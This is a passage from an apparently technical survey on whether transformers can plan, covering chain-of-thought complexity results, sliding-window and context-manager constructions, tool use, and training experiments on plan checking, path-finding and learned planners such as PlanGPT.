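| Unlimited | Everything computable | Softmax, with scores scaled by log n | Grows with running time | Jiang and colleagues |

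In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) say they know of no other proof for softmax transformers of fixed size. Their own softmax construction avoids the exponential slowdown and needs only about one token per machine step, but its number of layers and vector size grow with the logarithm of the running time. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, so numerical precision is a weak reason to doubt that real models could carry out long computations.

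### What polynomially many tokens can do for planning

With polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Some transformer can therefore solve any Blocksworld problem this way, as long as it does not have to find the shortest plan. The same is true of Logistics and every other domain with a polynomial-time algorithm.

If P ≠ PSPACE, no transformer can decide plan existence in general with polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens. If P = PSPACE, some transformer can, at least under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions. A proof that a polynomially long chain of thought is not enough would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE.

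As of December 2026, nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE. A proof that P ≠ NP would be sufficient, because NP lies inside PSPACE. But Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported on 25 November that P versus NP was also open. Maier describes a public attempt in which AI agents had produced 457 computer-checked lemmas in about twenty hours. The results were small, and none of the project's lines of attack had yet reached a milestone.

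Maier lists three proven barriers that rule out whole families of proofs for P versus NP. One of them, relativization, also applies to P versus PSPACE. Many arguments, including the usual diagonal arguments, remain valid if every program can get answers to some fixed type of question in a single step. Suppose, for example, that every program can learn in one step whether any given STRIPS problem has a plan. A polynomial-time program could then solve every PSPACE problem by translating it into a STRIPS problem and getting the answer. P and PSPACE are equal in this setting, so an argument that remains valid there cannot prove that they differ.

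Two other limits do not depend on unproven conjectures. If the planner has to write out its plan, polynomially many tokens are too few for problems such as the binary counter, whose only plan is exponentially long. Polynomially many tokens are also too few to decide plan existence for all lifted problems with the schemas in the input, because that takes more than polynomial memory.

### A fixed model with a growing window

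PSPACE limits memory and not time, so a better match for planning is a model that can write for as long as it likes but can read only a limited amount of text. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, analyse this case. They consider transformers with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter. Each new token may depend only on the last s(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input and s(n) is at least n. WINDOW[s(n)] stands for the problems that such transformers can solve, and SPACE[s(n)] for those that a Turing machine can solve with s(n) tape cells, ignoring constant factors in both cases. The main theorem is

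WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

One direction is straightforward because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens, computing the next one, and deleting the oldest. Tokens outside the window can't affect later ones, so the machine needs no other record.

For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue. At each step, the oldest token drops out at one end and a new one joins at the other. Post machines, a model of computation from 1936, work the same way and can compute everything that Turing machines can. The queue stores the tape, and the machine cycles through it, copying each cell unchanged until it reaches the one it has to change.

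Suppose the tape is 1 0 1 1, the head is on the third cell, and the rule is to replace the 1 with a 0 and move right. The model copies the first two symbols, writes 0 in place of the third, records that the head moves to the next cell, and copies the last symbol. The four newest tokens are now the updated tape, 1 0 0 1, and the old version has left the window. A move to the left takes more bookkeeping because the model has already copied the cell the head moves to.

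The transformer that does this has one layer with one attention head. Each token combines a tape symbol with an internal state of the machine. The position encoding gives the oldest token in the window a value of 2, the current token a value of 1 and all others 0. Hard attention picks the token with the highest value, so it retrieves the oldest one. The small network after the attention step contains the machine's rules and computes the next token from the retrieved symbol and the current state. For longer inputs, an explicit formula changes the position encoding to move the 2 further back, and all other weights stay the same.

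A cycle through the queue takes about s tokens, so a computation of t steps on s cells takes on the order of t·s tokens. In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduce this number by dividing the tape among several queues of increasing length. The short queues hold the symbols near the head and cycle quickly, and the model rarely needs to move symbols into or out of the long ones. The number of tokens per machine step is then proportional to s^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of layers times the number of attention averages per layer. Li and Wang put K at about 1,000 to 10,000 for modern language models. With two tapes and K = 6,000, this factor is at most 2 for tapes of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells.

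A context window of polynomial length, the important case for planning, lets transformers decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. One Turing machine can decide plan existence for every STRIPS problem, using the halving procedure that proves planning is in PSPACE. A single fixed set of weights can therefore do the same, provided the window grows polynomially with the problem and the model may write exponentially many tokens. Under these conditions, the claim that no transformer can be a general planner is false as a statement about expressivity, but this does not show that training would find such weights.

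The halving procedure saves memory but can take an impractical amount of time. For ten blocks, described by 110 facts, it needs about 48,000 bits of memory, which would fit in the context windows of many current models at one bit per token, but it might make up to 10³⁶⁷⁵ single-action checks. A search that stores every arrangement it has visited would be far faster, since there are only about 59 million arrangements. Storing them all at 110 bits each would require a window of about 6.5 billion tokens.

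Lifted planning with the schemas in the input remains out of reach even with unlimited tokens, because a polynomial window provides only polynomial memory.

Li and Wang add that the transformer could run Levin's universal search, so nobody has to supply an algorithm for each task. This method, published in 1973, applies to any problem whose solutions a program can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks whatever they output. Levin proved that this is as fast as the fastest algorithm for the problem, up to a constant factor. Li and Wang mention planning as an example.

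The weakness of this idea is the size of the constant factor. A 1,000-bit program gets roughly one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the running time, so the search may take about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running that program alone. Levin's search also never stops if there is no solution, so it cannot by itself determine that no plan exists.

### The 30-bit counter

The binary counter shows the difference between memory and time. A state of the 30-bit counter fits in 30 tokens, one for each bit, but its only plan has 1,073,741,823 actions.

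A model could write one token for each action, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, but it would then have to recover the current bits from its earlier tokens. The highest bit changes only once, about halfway through, so near the end the model would have to look back about half a billion tokens. Over the whole run, each layer would compare about 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs of positions.

If the model instead rewrites all 30 bits after each action, a window of a few dozen tokens is enough. The chain grows to about 32 billion tokens, which takes ten years to generate at 100 tokens per second. But each token is compared with only about 30 others, so the number of pairs falls by a factor of about 600,000, to roughly 10¹².

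Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a format that combines the two. The model writes some ordinary chain of thought, then a summary, and continues from the summary alone. For the counter, it could list 30 actions, write out the 30 bits and repeat. This takes about two tokens per action, or 2.1 billion in total, and needs a window of less than a hundred tokens. In general, their construction simulates t machine steps on s cells with a number of tokens proportional to t and a window proportional to s.

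These figures assume that the counter's rules are built into the weights. A general planner reads the rules from the prompt, which eventually falls outside a sliding window, so the model would have to keep copying the problem along with the state. The counter's 30 actions contain about 1,400 mentions of facts, so a full description takes several thousand tokens. Copying it after every action would make the chain trillions of tokens long.

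### How short a chain can be

The simulations show how many tokens are enough. Proofs that a task needs many tokens are much rarer, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results, which are for transformers in which each attention step picks a single position.

| Task | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | Tokens known to be enough |
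|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s in N bits even? | N | N |
| Multiply two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Find the median of N numbers | N | N |
| Does a path of one-way links lead from s to t? | Links × log of the number of points | The same |

The proof for the first task begins by fixing some of the input bits so that the attention steps attend to those bits and not to most of the others. Every vector in the computation then depends on at most a constant number of free bits. Fixing a constant number of additional bits therefore determines the next token, and fixing a constant number per token determines the entire chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines the answer while most of the input bits are still free. But changing any single bit changes whether the number of 1s is even, so such a short chain cannot solve the task.

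For path-finding, which is planning with a complete list of states and moves, the bound is roughly the length of that list. Amiri and colleagues prove it for a family of graphs simple enough for TC0 circuits to find the paths, so the bound does not depend on any conjecture about TC0. They also show that a hard-attention transformer that writes only dots before it answers needs more than polynomially many dots to tell whether the number of 1s in its input is even, although N meaningful tokens are enough.

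These bounds are worst-case and apply only to hard attention. With average-hard or softmax attention, a transformer can in principle count the 1s in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention allows much shorter chains that transformers can also learn in training.

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on memory implies that a transformer, even one with softmax attention, cannot decide plan existence itself in general with far fewer than N/log N tokens, where N is the length of the problem's text. A Turing machine with m tape cells translates into a planning problem of length about m log m, because each cell needs a fixed number of actions and naming a cell takes about log m digits. If so few tokens were enough for all such problems, a program that simulated the transformer could determine whether the machine accepts using far less memory than m cells, which would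 contradict the space hierarchy theorem.

A chain of thought that decides plan existence must therefore grow almost in proportion to the length of the problem. No one has proved that it must grow faster than any polynomial, since such a proof would show that P ≠ PSPACE.

### Latent thought and looped transformers

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while the vector the model computes it from has thousands of numbers. In latent thought, the model passes on such vectors instead of converting them to tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares chain of thought with two forms of latent thought. One feeds the final vector back as the next input. The other, the looped transformer, sends the vectors at all positions through the same layers again.

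The proofs represent a computation as a circuit. Chain of thought evaluates the circuit one gate at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the circuit's size. Latent thought can compute all the gates at one level together, so the number of rounds grows only with the depth. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20 might take on the order of a million tokens with chain of thought, but only about 20 rounds with latent thought. Latent thought needs a much larger network to do this, because its vectors must hold the values of all the gates.

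With a number of rounds proportional to (log n)ᵏ, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class solvable by polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. Chain of thought with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. In both cases, Xu and Sato allow a separate model for each input length.

Chain of thought has an advantage over the latent models in the comparison when randomness helps. A model can choose its tokens at random and use many samples to estimate how many solutions a problem has, even when counting them exactly is infeasible. The latent models are deterministic and, under standard conjectures, cannot do this for some problems.

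For planning, memory matters more than the number of rounds. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) examines looped transformers that carry only a small state from one round to the next. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers gives the model 65,536 bits of working memory, however long it runs. Under a standard conjecture, such small-memory loops cannot decide the hardest problems in P, which a polynomially long chain of thought can. One of these problems is the easy form of planning in which no action deletes a fact and all preconditions are positive.

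Zhang's limit does not apply to looped transformers that keep a vector at every position, because their memory grows with the input. If they have polynomial size and run for polynomially many rounds, they perform only polynomially many operations, so they can decide whether a plan exists only if P = PSPACE. With unlimited rounds, their polynomial memory keeps them within PSPACE, the same limit as for a model with a polynomial context window.

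## Proofs about systems with a fixed context window and tools

The positive results about chain of thought rely on a context window, numerical precision or network that grows with the problem. A deployed model has a fixed context window, number format and set of weights. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* that such results therefore describe a family of models, each able to handle inputs up to some length, rather than a single model that could be released.

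### One system or a growing family

A type of system is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, some single system of that type computes it on inputs of any length. Cui and colleagues classify earlier proofs by which resources must grow. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the window must hold the whole input and every token written so far, and the precision grows with the logarithm of that length. Li and Wang keep the precision constant, but their window grows with the memory the computation uses. Cui and colleagues compare these results to a 1972 theorem about circuits, which says that any problem solvable in t steps has, for each input length, a circuit of about t² gates. The theorem doesn't make a circuit a universal computer, because each circuit handles only one input length.

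The comparison with circuit families overstates the weakness of some of the proofs. A circuit family can use a different circuit for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal keep the same weights and increase only the context window and the precision. The objection applies better to Brösamle and Eckstein. The number of parameters in their network grows with the cube of the logarithm of the memory limit, so a higher limit requires a different network.

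Researchers disagree about whether the context window is part of the model. Cui and colleagues took up the subject because of a blog post, Akhlaghpour's *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023). The post originally argued that it was easy to show that they are not, because a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this argument. An attention layer applies the same weights to however many positions it receives, so the weights do not set a maximum length. A model may still perform badly on texts much longer than those it was trained on. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, define a transformer as a function of exactly N tokens.

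### What the context manager contributes

The fixed system has three parts. The transformer reads up to N tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, for example the most probable. The context manager is software that selects which tokens the transformer reads when the text no longer fits in the window. All three parts stay the same for every input, but the text the context manager stores may grow.

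A context manager that could run arbitrary programs would make the system Turing-complete no matter what the transformer did. Cui and colleagues therefore consider only simple managers, which keep text in a queue and add, move or delete a few tokens at a time.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace old text with a summary. In the version Cui and colleagues analyse, the manager fills the window with input, prompts the model for a summary of limited length, replaces the old text with it and continues reading. A Turing machine can simulate this by reading the input once and storing only the current window. A window of N tokens has a fixed number of possible contents, so the machine has a fixed number of configurations and the system can recognise only regular languages.

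Plan existence is not a regular language, even for problems without any actions. Suppose a problem lists the initial positions of n switches, each on or off, and then the positions they must have at the end. With no actions, a plan exists only if the two lists match. There are 2ⁿ possible first lists, so a system with fewer than 2ⁿ configurations must be in the same configuration after reading two different ones. It then gives the same answer for both, even when the goal matches only one. A system with constant memory therefore fails on long enough problems, even though they require no search.

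Brösamle and Eckstein's simulation through summaries escapes this limit only because its window grows with the memory the machine uses.

An appending context manager gives the model the first N tokens of the stored text, adds the new token to the end and deletes the first token. The text stays the same length, so a Turing machine can simulate the system with memory proportional to the input length.

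The converse also holds, even with a window of two tokens. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that simple rules, each turning two symbols into one, can simulate any machine with linear memory as the text rotates past the window. The text forms the same kind of queue as in Li and Wang's proof, but the context manager stores it outside the window. Cui and colleagues add a one-layer transformer that can carry out any such set of rules. Two attention averages mix the two tokens in different proportions, the small network recovers both tokens from the mixtures, and one neuron for each possible pair selects the output.

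For planning, the halving procedure needs about 4n² bits for n facts, which can exceed the length of the problem. This system uses its text as memory, so adding blank symbols to the prompt gives it more. About 48,000 blanks, at one bit each, are enough for the ten-block problem. One fixed system can therefore decide plan existence for every STRIPS problem if the prompt includes enough blanks. If it could do so without the blanks, ordinary programs could simulate guessing programs with far less extra memory than Savitch's theorem uses.

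Chatbots normally generate text by continuing from the most recent tokens. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that reading at the front while writing at the end may seem peculiar for a model trained to predict the token right after its window. A fixed-size window that just discards the oldest tokens gives only constant memory.

If the model may add two tokens while the manager deletes one, the text can grow, and the system becomes Turing-complete.

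**External memory.** *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, connected to an external memory, can simulate a universal Turing machine. Such a machine can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. Here, a dictionary of named values takes the place of the tape. In each cycle, the software fetches a prompt from the dictionary, inserts stored values, runs the model and stores any assignments in its output. The simulated machine has 15 states and two symbols, so there are only 30 combinations to check, however long the computation.

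Schuurmans limited the software to operations that a finite automaton can perform, to keep it from doing the main computation. The 2024 paper still criticizes this design because the external parsers "offload computational responsibility from the language model".

| What happens to text beyond the window | Memory | Can one system decide plan existence at every size? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of limited length replace it | Constant | No |
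| The model reads at the front and adds one token for each one deleted | Proportional to the prompt | Yes, if the prompt includes enough blanks |
| The same, but the model may add two tokens | Unlimited | Yes, including lifted problems |
| The model reads and writes external memory | Unlimited | Yes, including lifted problems |

### Universal computation with real and random weights

The results for two-token windows also allow direct tests of released models, because a finite set of rules covers every possible computation. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote one prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt with which a Llama 4 model applied them all. Both tests always used the model's most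 probable token, so the outputs were repeatable.

Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained a separate encoder and decoder to find a suitable code for each of the 249 symbols, and left the network unchanged. Above a certain size, the untrained networks carried out every rule.

They conclude that reported failures, including those cited as evidence that language models cannot plan, do not come from an inherent computational limit. In their account, training improves programmability, or how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired computation.

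The proof counters the claim that no system built on a fixed transformer could carry out the computation. It is weak evidence about planning ability because it holds for random weights. In this loop, the network only has to look up one of 1,857 rules at each step, and a printed table would work just as well. A universal computer needs a planning program in order to plan, and the proof does not supply one.

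### Every physical computer has finite memory

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, and therefore a finite number of states. Strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton, and with enough switches it would also fail the list-matching problem, even if it were running the best classical planner. If a fixed window disqualifies a model as a general planner, then finite memory seems to disqualify every other system too, and no general planner exists or ever will.

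The usual defence of ordinary computers is that their programs do not set the limit, since someone can add memory and run the same planner on a larger problem. Noosphere89 (2025), in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, defends calling finite computers Turing-complete, while a commenter, jbash, insists that this is wrong. For planning, the choice of term matters little as long as the same standard applies to computers and transformers. A critic who counts a laptop's planner as general because the laptop's memory could grow must also allow the transformer's context window or external memory to grow.

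A classical planner provably works the same way with more memory, but a transformer with a longer window might not. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu et al., 2026) gives two reasons to expect this problem, both for transformers with chain of thought and no limit on the window.

Their first theorem assumes that numbers in the network have a fixed number of digits. Rounding then makes the position encodings repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero. No such transformer can evaluate every sum of the form 1 + 1 + 1 + …, where each added 1 changes the answer. The theorem does not directly cover plan existence, which has only two possible answers.

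The second theorem allows unlimited precision. In a transformer with L layers, changing one of n tokens (other than the last) changes the scores for the next token by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the transformer. The reason is that each attention weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so a single token's influence fades. Suppose the model must always prefer its chosen token by some fixed margin. For two long enough prompts that differ in one token, it then writes the same first token. The two texts still differ in only one place, so the second token is the same as well, and so on to the end of the chain. Two planning problems can differ in a single goal fact that makes one of them unsolvable, so no transformer can decide plan existence at every length with a fixed margin.

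This limit matters only for prompts far longer than any used in practice. With 32 layers, the factor multiplying C falls below 1 only for prompts of more than about 10⁶⁸ tokens. The proof also assumes that attention scores stay within fixed bounds. Jiang and colleagues' Turing-complete transformer avoids the limit by multiplying its scores by log n.

### What remains when the limits are numbers

A context window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about 17 million bits, or two megabytes. The list-matching argument therefore shows that an error is guaranteed only when the problem has more than about 17 million switches, and it gives no reason to expect failure on a problem that fits comfortably in the window.

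The halving procedure would fit in two megabytes for problems with up to about 2,000 facts, or 500 facts if each token stores only one bit. But it would take far too long, so the number of tokens a model may write usually matters more than the number it can read. With occasional summaries, a budget of a million tokens is enough for an 18-bit binary counter but not a 19-bit one, even though both leave the window almost empty.

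Other problems are far below both limits. Any Blocksworld problem with 100 blocks has a plan of at most 200 moves. A model that rewrote the whole arrangement after every move, with one token per block, would use roughly 20,000 tokens.

A small memory seriously limits search. A record of every arrangement of ten blocks is several hundred times the size of the million-token window, but a laptop can store it in about 800 megabytes.

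So the finite-window objection holds only in the sense that a model with a particular window and token budget cannot handle problems that require more of either. For a given method, one can calculate where this limit lies, as one can for a classical planner on a given machine.

### Tools and the question of credit

An agent that can run code can use the computer's memory and processor. It can call a search program that stores millions of states, so the network's computational limits do not apply to the agent. Cui and colleagues state that if the context manager can execute Python programs, the system is Turing-complete "regardless of T", where T is the transformer. However, if P ≠ PSPACE, the search program must still take more than polynomial time on some problems, whether an agent or a person runs it.

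The phrase "regardless of T" also explains why sceptics are unimpressed. If the system could plan with any transformer, they see no reason to call the transformer the planner. Even Vishal Sikka accepts that added components can overcome a model's limits.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) distinguish two roles in the LLM-Modulo framework: the external checkers guarantee correctness, while the model has to find a plan. In their tests on travel itineraries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 4.4% of the problems alone and 25% with up to ten attempts and feedback. In the other 75%, it never produced a correct plan for the checkers to accept. These models are old, but newer ones still have to find the plan, and the checkers still guarantee that it is correct.

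The sceptics' case is stronger when the tool is a solver rather than a checker. If a model translates a request into STRIPS and a classical planner solves the resulting problem, the planner has found the plan. The complexity argument concerns planning and does not address the translation, which may still be difficult and valuable work.

Qiao and colleagues prove that, for every Turing machine, there is an agent that simulates it using two transformers, a memory, and a few tools that run in linear time. One transformer decides what to do next, and the other does it. To keep this claim about the whole system meaningful, they restrict the tools, which are the same for every Turing machine and so cannot contain the machine's program. The transformers contain the machine's rules and apply one of them in each cycle. The numerical precision the agent needs depends on the machine but not on the length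 of the input.

They also compared the two set-ups on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. In one, a model answered in a single response, with room to reason. In the other, the model chose an operation, the software fetched its two numbers, the model calculated the result, and the software wrote it back into the expression. At 30 operations, this loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because a mistake in any cycle makes the final answer wrong. The software did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on errors, so the gains on long expressions show that an external memory can help a model do more of the work itself.

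Neither way of assigning credit is right for every agent. A program that decides whether a plan exists by trying one state after another fits on a page. If a transformer prints this program for every planning problem and an interpreter runs it on the problem's text, the agent is a general planner, given enough time and memory, although the transformer has done nothing that depends on the problem. But if a transformer analyzes an unfamiliar problem and writes a search program that exploits its structure, the method comes from the transformer, and the interpreter supplies only time and memory.

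## Training experiments: what transformers learn, as opposed to what they could express

Most of the positive proofs so far depend on hand-constructed weights, which training may never find. Training fits a model to a finite set of examples, and many settings of the weights fit those examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. If no plan in the training set has more than 100 actions, two models can give the same outputs on the whole set and still differ on a plan of 101 actions. Researchers therefore have to train transformers to find out what transformers learn.

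### Checking long plans after training on short ones

Plan checking is a good test case because a constant-depth circuit can do it, by finding the last action that changed each fact. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer can learn from short examples to check much longer plans correctly.

Their main tool is C\*-RASP, a small programming language for describing methods that a transformer can learn from short inputs and apply to long ones. Its predecessor, C-RASP, can count how many earlier tokens have some property, and can compare, add and subtract such counts. Attention is well suited to counting because it can average over all positions, which gives the count divided by the input length. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised form of training on short inputs produces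 a transformer that also handles longer ones. C-RASP assumes a fixed set of tokens, but a larger planning problem may contain blocks that appeared in no training example. C\*-RASP therefore adds an operation that tests whether two tokens name the same object, whatever the object.

The idealised training picks the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to a certain length. Only finitely many methods are simple enough to be candidates, so training on longer inputs eventually rules out all the wrong ones. The theorem does not give the length at which this happens, and real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs.

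Whether plan checking has a C\*-RASP program depends on how actions affect facts. In a well-formed domain, no action adds a fact that already holds or deletes one that does not. Blocksworld is well-formed. For example, moving block C from block A to the table adds "C is on the table" and "A is clear", which must both have been false, and deletes "C is on A", which must have been true.

In such a domain, additions and deletions of the same fact alternate, so counting them is enough to tell whether the fact holds. Take a bag that starts empty, with an action "add red" that requires the bag to contain no red ball and an action "remove red" that requires one. After two additions and one removal, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, so the bag contains red. Now suppose both actions are always possible, and "add red" has no effect if red is already there. The plans "add, remove, add" and "add, add, remove"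 have the same counts, but only the first leaves red in the bag. The checker now has to find the most recent relevant action, which could be any distance back. Sarrof and colleagues prove that no C\*-RASP program can do this in general.

Conditional effects, which depend on the state in which the action happens, cause a different problem. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. A light's state therefore depends on whether the number of presses affecting it is odd or even, which C\*-RASP cannot determine either.

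To test these predictions, Sarrof and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. The input contained the initial state, the plan and the goal, and the model had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" without chain of thought. They used the bag domain, Lights Out, and a domain in which a robot with a battery carries balls between rooms. They ran each experiment with four random seeds.

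| Type of domain | How to tell whether a fact holds | Prediction | Result on plans of 101–200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletions | It held at the start or some action added it | Generalizes | High accuracy (robot) |
| Well-formed | Count additions and deletions | Generalizes | High accuracy (robot, bags), perfect in Lights Out |
| STRIPS with redundant effects | Find the last relevant action | Fails in some domains | Accuracy falls as plans get longer (bags) |
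| Conditional effects | May require telling odd from even | Fails in some domains | No better than chance (Lights Out) |

In the bag and robot domains, the longer plans also involved more objects than any training example. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied only the number of objects or only the plan length.

The failures are in length generalization, at least without chain of thought, and do not come from the limit on what a forward pass can compute. TC0 circuits can find the last relevant action and tell odd numbers from even ones, and another group had already proved that a transformer with hard attention can check any STRIPS plan.

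The way a problem is written can also determine whether the model generalizes. The successful version of Lights Out has a separate action for every combination of states that a press can affect, such as "press the corner light while it is on and both its neighbours are off". On the 5 × 5 board this raises the number of actions from 25 to 512, but the model then generalizes perfectly. Whoever writes the plan now does part of the work, because the name of each action reveals the states of the lights it affects. Many domains need no such rewriting, since the standard problem generators produce only well-formed problems for 70% of the domains in the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

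### Learning to find paths

The simplest form of planning is finding a path through a graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can express a solution to this task and examines what one learns in training. The transformer learns a single graph from examples, each giving a start, a target and a path between them. It then has to write a path for a new start and target.

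The existence proof requires only one layer with one attention head, provided the vectors have about as many entries as the graph has nodes. The weights store two tables, one recording which nodes link directly to which others and one recording which nodes can reach which targets. At each step, the model picks a node that the current node links to and that can reach the target.

For a simplified one-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues prove that the model learns the links in the training examples but only partly learns which nodes can reach which targets. It learns that node k can reach target t only if some training path to t went through k. Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3 and 3→4→5, and node 1 also has a link to a dead end, node 6. A person asked for a path from 1 to 5 would join the two known paths. No training path to 5 goes through node 2, so the model does not learn to prefer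 2 to 6. Training even works against choosing 2, because every update where the target is 5 and the next node is not 2 lowers the weight that connects 2 with 5, and no example raises it.

Experiments with standard transformers gave the same result. The graphs had 100 to 500 nodes, the models had one to six layers, and the vectors had 120 entries. Accuracy was high on the smallest graphs and fell as the number of nodes grew beyond the number of vector entries. Accuracy was much lower in most cases for pairs that required joining several training paths, even with six layers and six heads.

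This is weak evidence about general planning, because these models memorised one graph, while a general planner reads each new problem from its prompt. The limit also comes from the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next node in each example but not for inferring connections that the examples do not show. Wang and colleagues suggest instead training on whether the whole path is valid.

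In the path-star task, the prompt lists all the links of a graph in random order. The graph has several arms of equal length that meet at a start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first step requires a decision, since every later node follows from the one before. In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan found that decoders choose the right arm no more often than chance.

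Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed standard next-token training. During training, the model predicts each node while reading the correct earlier nodes, so it can find every node after the first by looking up a single link. It learns this shortcut quickly, and after that it can learn to search only from the first node of each example. They concluded that next-token training is not enough for planning, and conjectured that harder planning tasks would have the same problem.

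Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this diagnosis. The experiments used eight-layer decoders with about 400,000 weights in their layers and 100 million training examples each. In the original task, these models failed even on a graph with nine nodes. Several small changes made the task learnable while keeping next-token training:

- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes during training
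- naming a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last one
- training on graphs of different sizes
- training on certain trees and testing on the original stars

These changes all give the model easier versions of the same search to learn from. If the target is only two links from the start, for example, the model has to trace back only two links. Some of the changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone cannot explain the failure.

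Frydenlund also tried a version of the task that required no choice. The model first had to list the arms, pairing the node next to the start with the node at the far end. It learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but it usually failed to match the two ends of an arm, and only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. The main difficulty was following a chain of links without writing down the nodes in between, even when the model had no choice to make.

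An earlier proof by Frydenlund shows that the number of layers needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the arm's length. Eight layers are plenty for an arm of five nodes, so the original failure came from training. The refutation is limited, though, because every remedy stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund reports that Saparov and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025 with more varied graphs. Their transformers learned to search small graphs but did worse as the graphs grew. Having the transformers write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, did not solve the problem, and Saparov and colleagues concluded that transformers struggle to learn to search.

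### Transformers trained as planners

Other researchers have trained transformers on complete planning problems. One of the best-known models is PlanGPT, a 2024 decoder with 117 million parameters that reads a problem and writes a plan. In *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) attribute its difficulty with larger problems partly to the many ways of writing the same problem. For example, there are 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight blocks, and the facts can come in any order. A transformer has to learn from examples that these versions are all the same problem, though this is obvious to a person.

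They built this knowledge into the training. The model reads two copies of each problem with different object names, and training penalises any difference in how it processes them. They also removed position encodings, so the order of the facts makes no difference. They trained a model with 16 million parameters to write plans and one with 7 million to estimate the distance to the goal. Each model trained for 12 hours on one graphics processor for each of four domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, a robot that moves balls between two rooms, and an agent that must visit every cell of a grid.

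With some help from ordinary software, the plan-writing model solved all the problems in three of the domains when they were similar in size to the training problems. PlanGPT's best results in those domains were between 44% and 67%. On problems larger than any used to train or select the model, the plan-writing model solved at best 13%, 79% and 64% in those three domains and none in Logistics, while PlanGPT never solved more than 2%. For several problems, the plan-writing model took seconds to find a shorter plan than a classical planner had found in two hours.

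Much of the success on larger problems came from the help of software. Working alone, the plan-writing model solved 7% of these problems in one domain and none in the others. The 79% and 64% came from a setting in which a program excluded impossible actions, carried out each chosen action and gave the model the new state, so the model had to choose good actions but did not have to keep track of their effects.

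The new models did worst in Logistics, although finding some plan there takes only polynomial time. It was also the only domain where PlanGPT outperformed them, solving up to 44% of the problems of familiar size against their 26%. Fritzsche and colleagues note that graph neural networks, which are often used for planning, also fail there because they cannot distinguish certain states. How hard a domain is for a learned planner evidently depends on more than its complexity class.

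*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) gives the software an even larger role. In its method, chain of computation, the transformer receives only one instruction at a time. It writes actions, new instructions and a pointer to the next instruction, and a program stores all of this in an external memory. The input therefore stays short however long the plan becomes.

Futuhi and Sturtevant support this design with a proof about a one-layer transformer in which relevant tokens get a higher attention score than irrelevant ones by a fixed margin. Each new irrelevant token takes a little attention away from the relevant ones, and as the text grows, the model's accuracy falls to that of a random guess. This result would not apply to a model that increased the margin for longer texts.

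They trained a separate small model for each domain.

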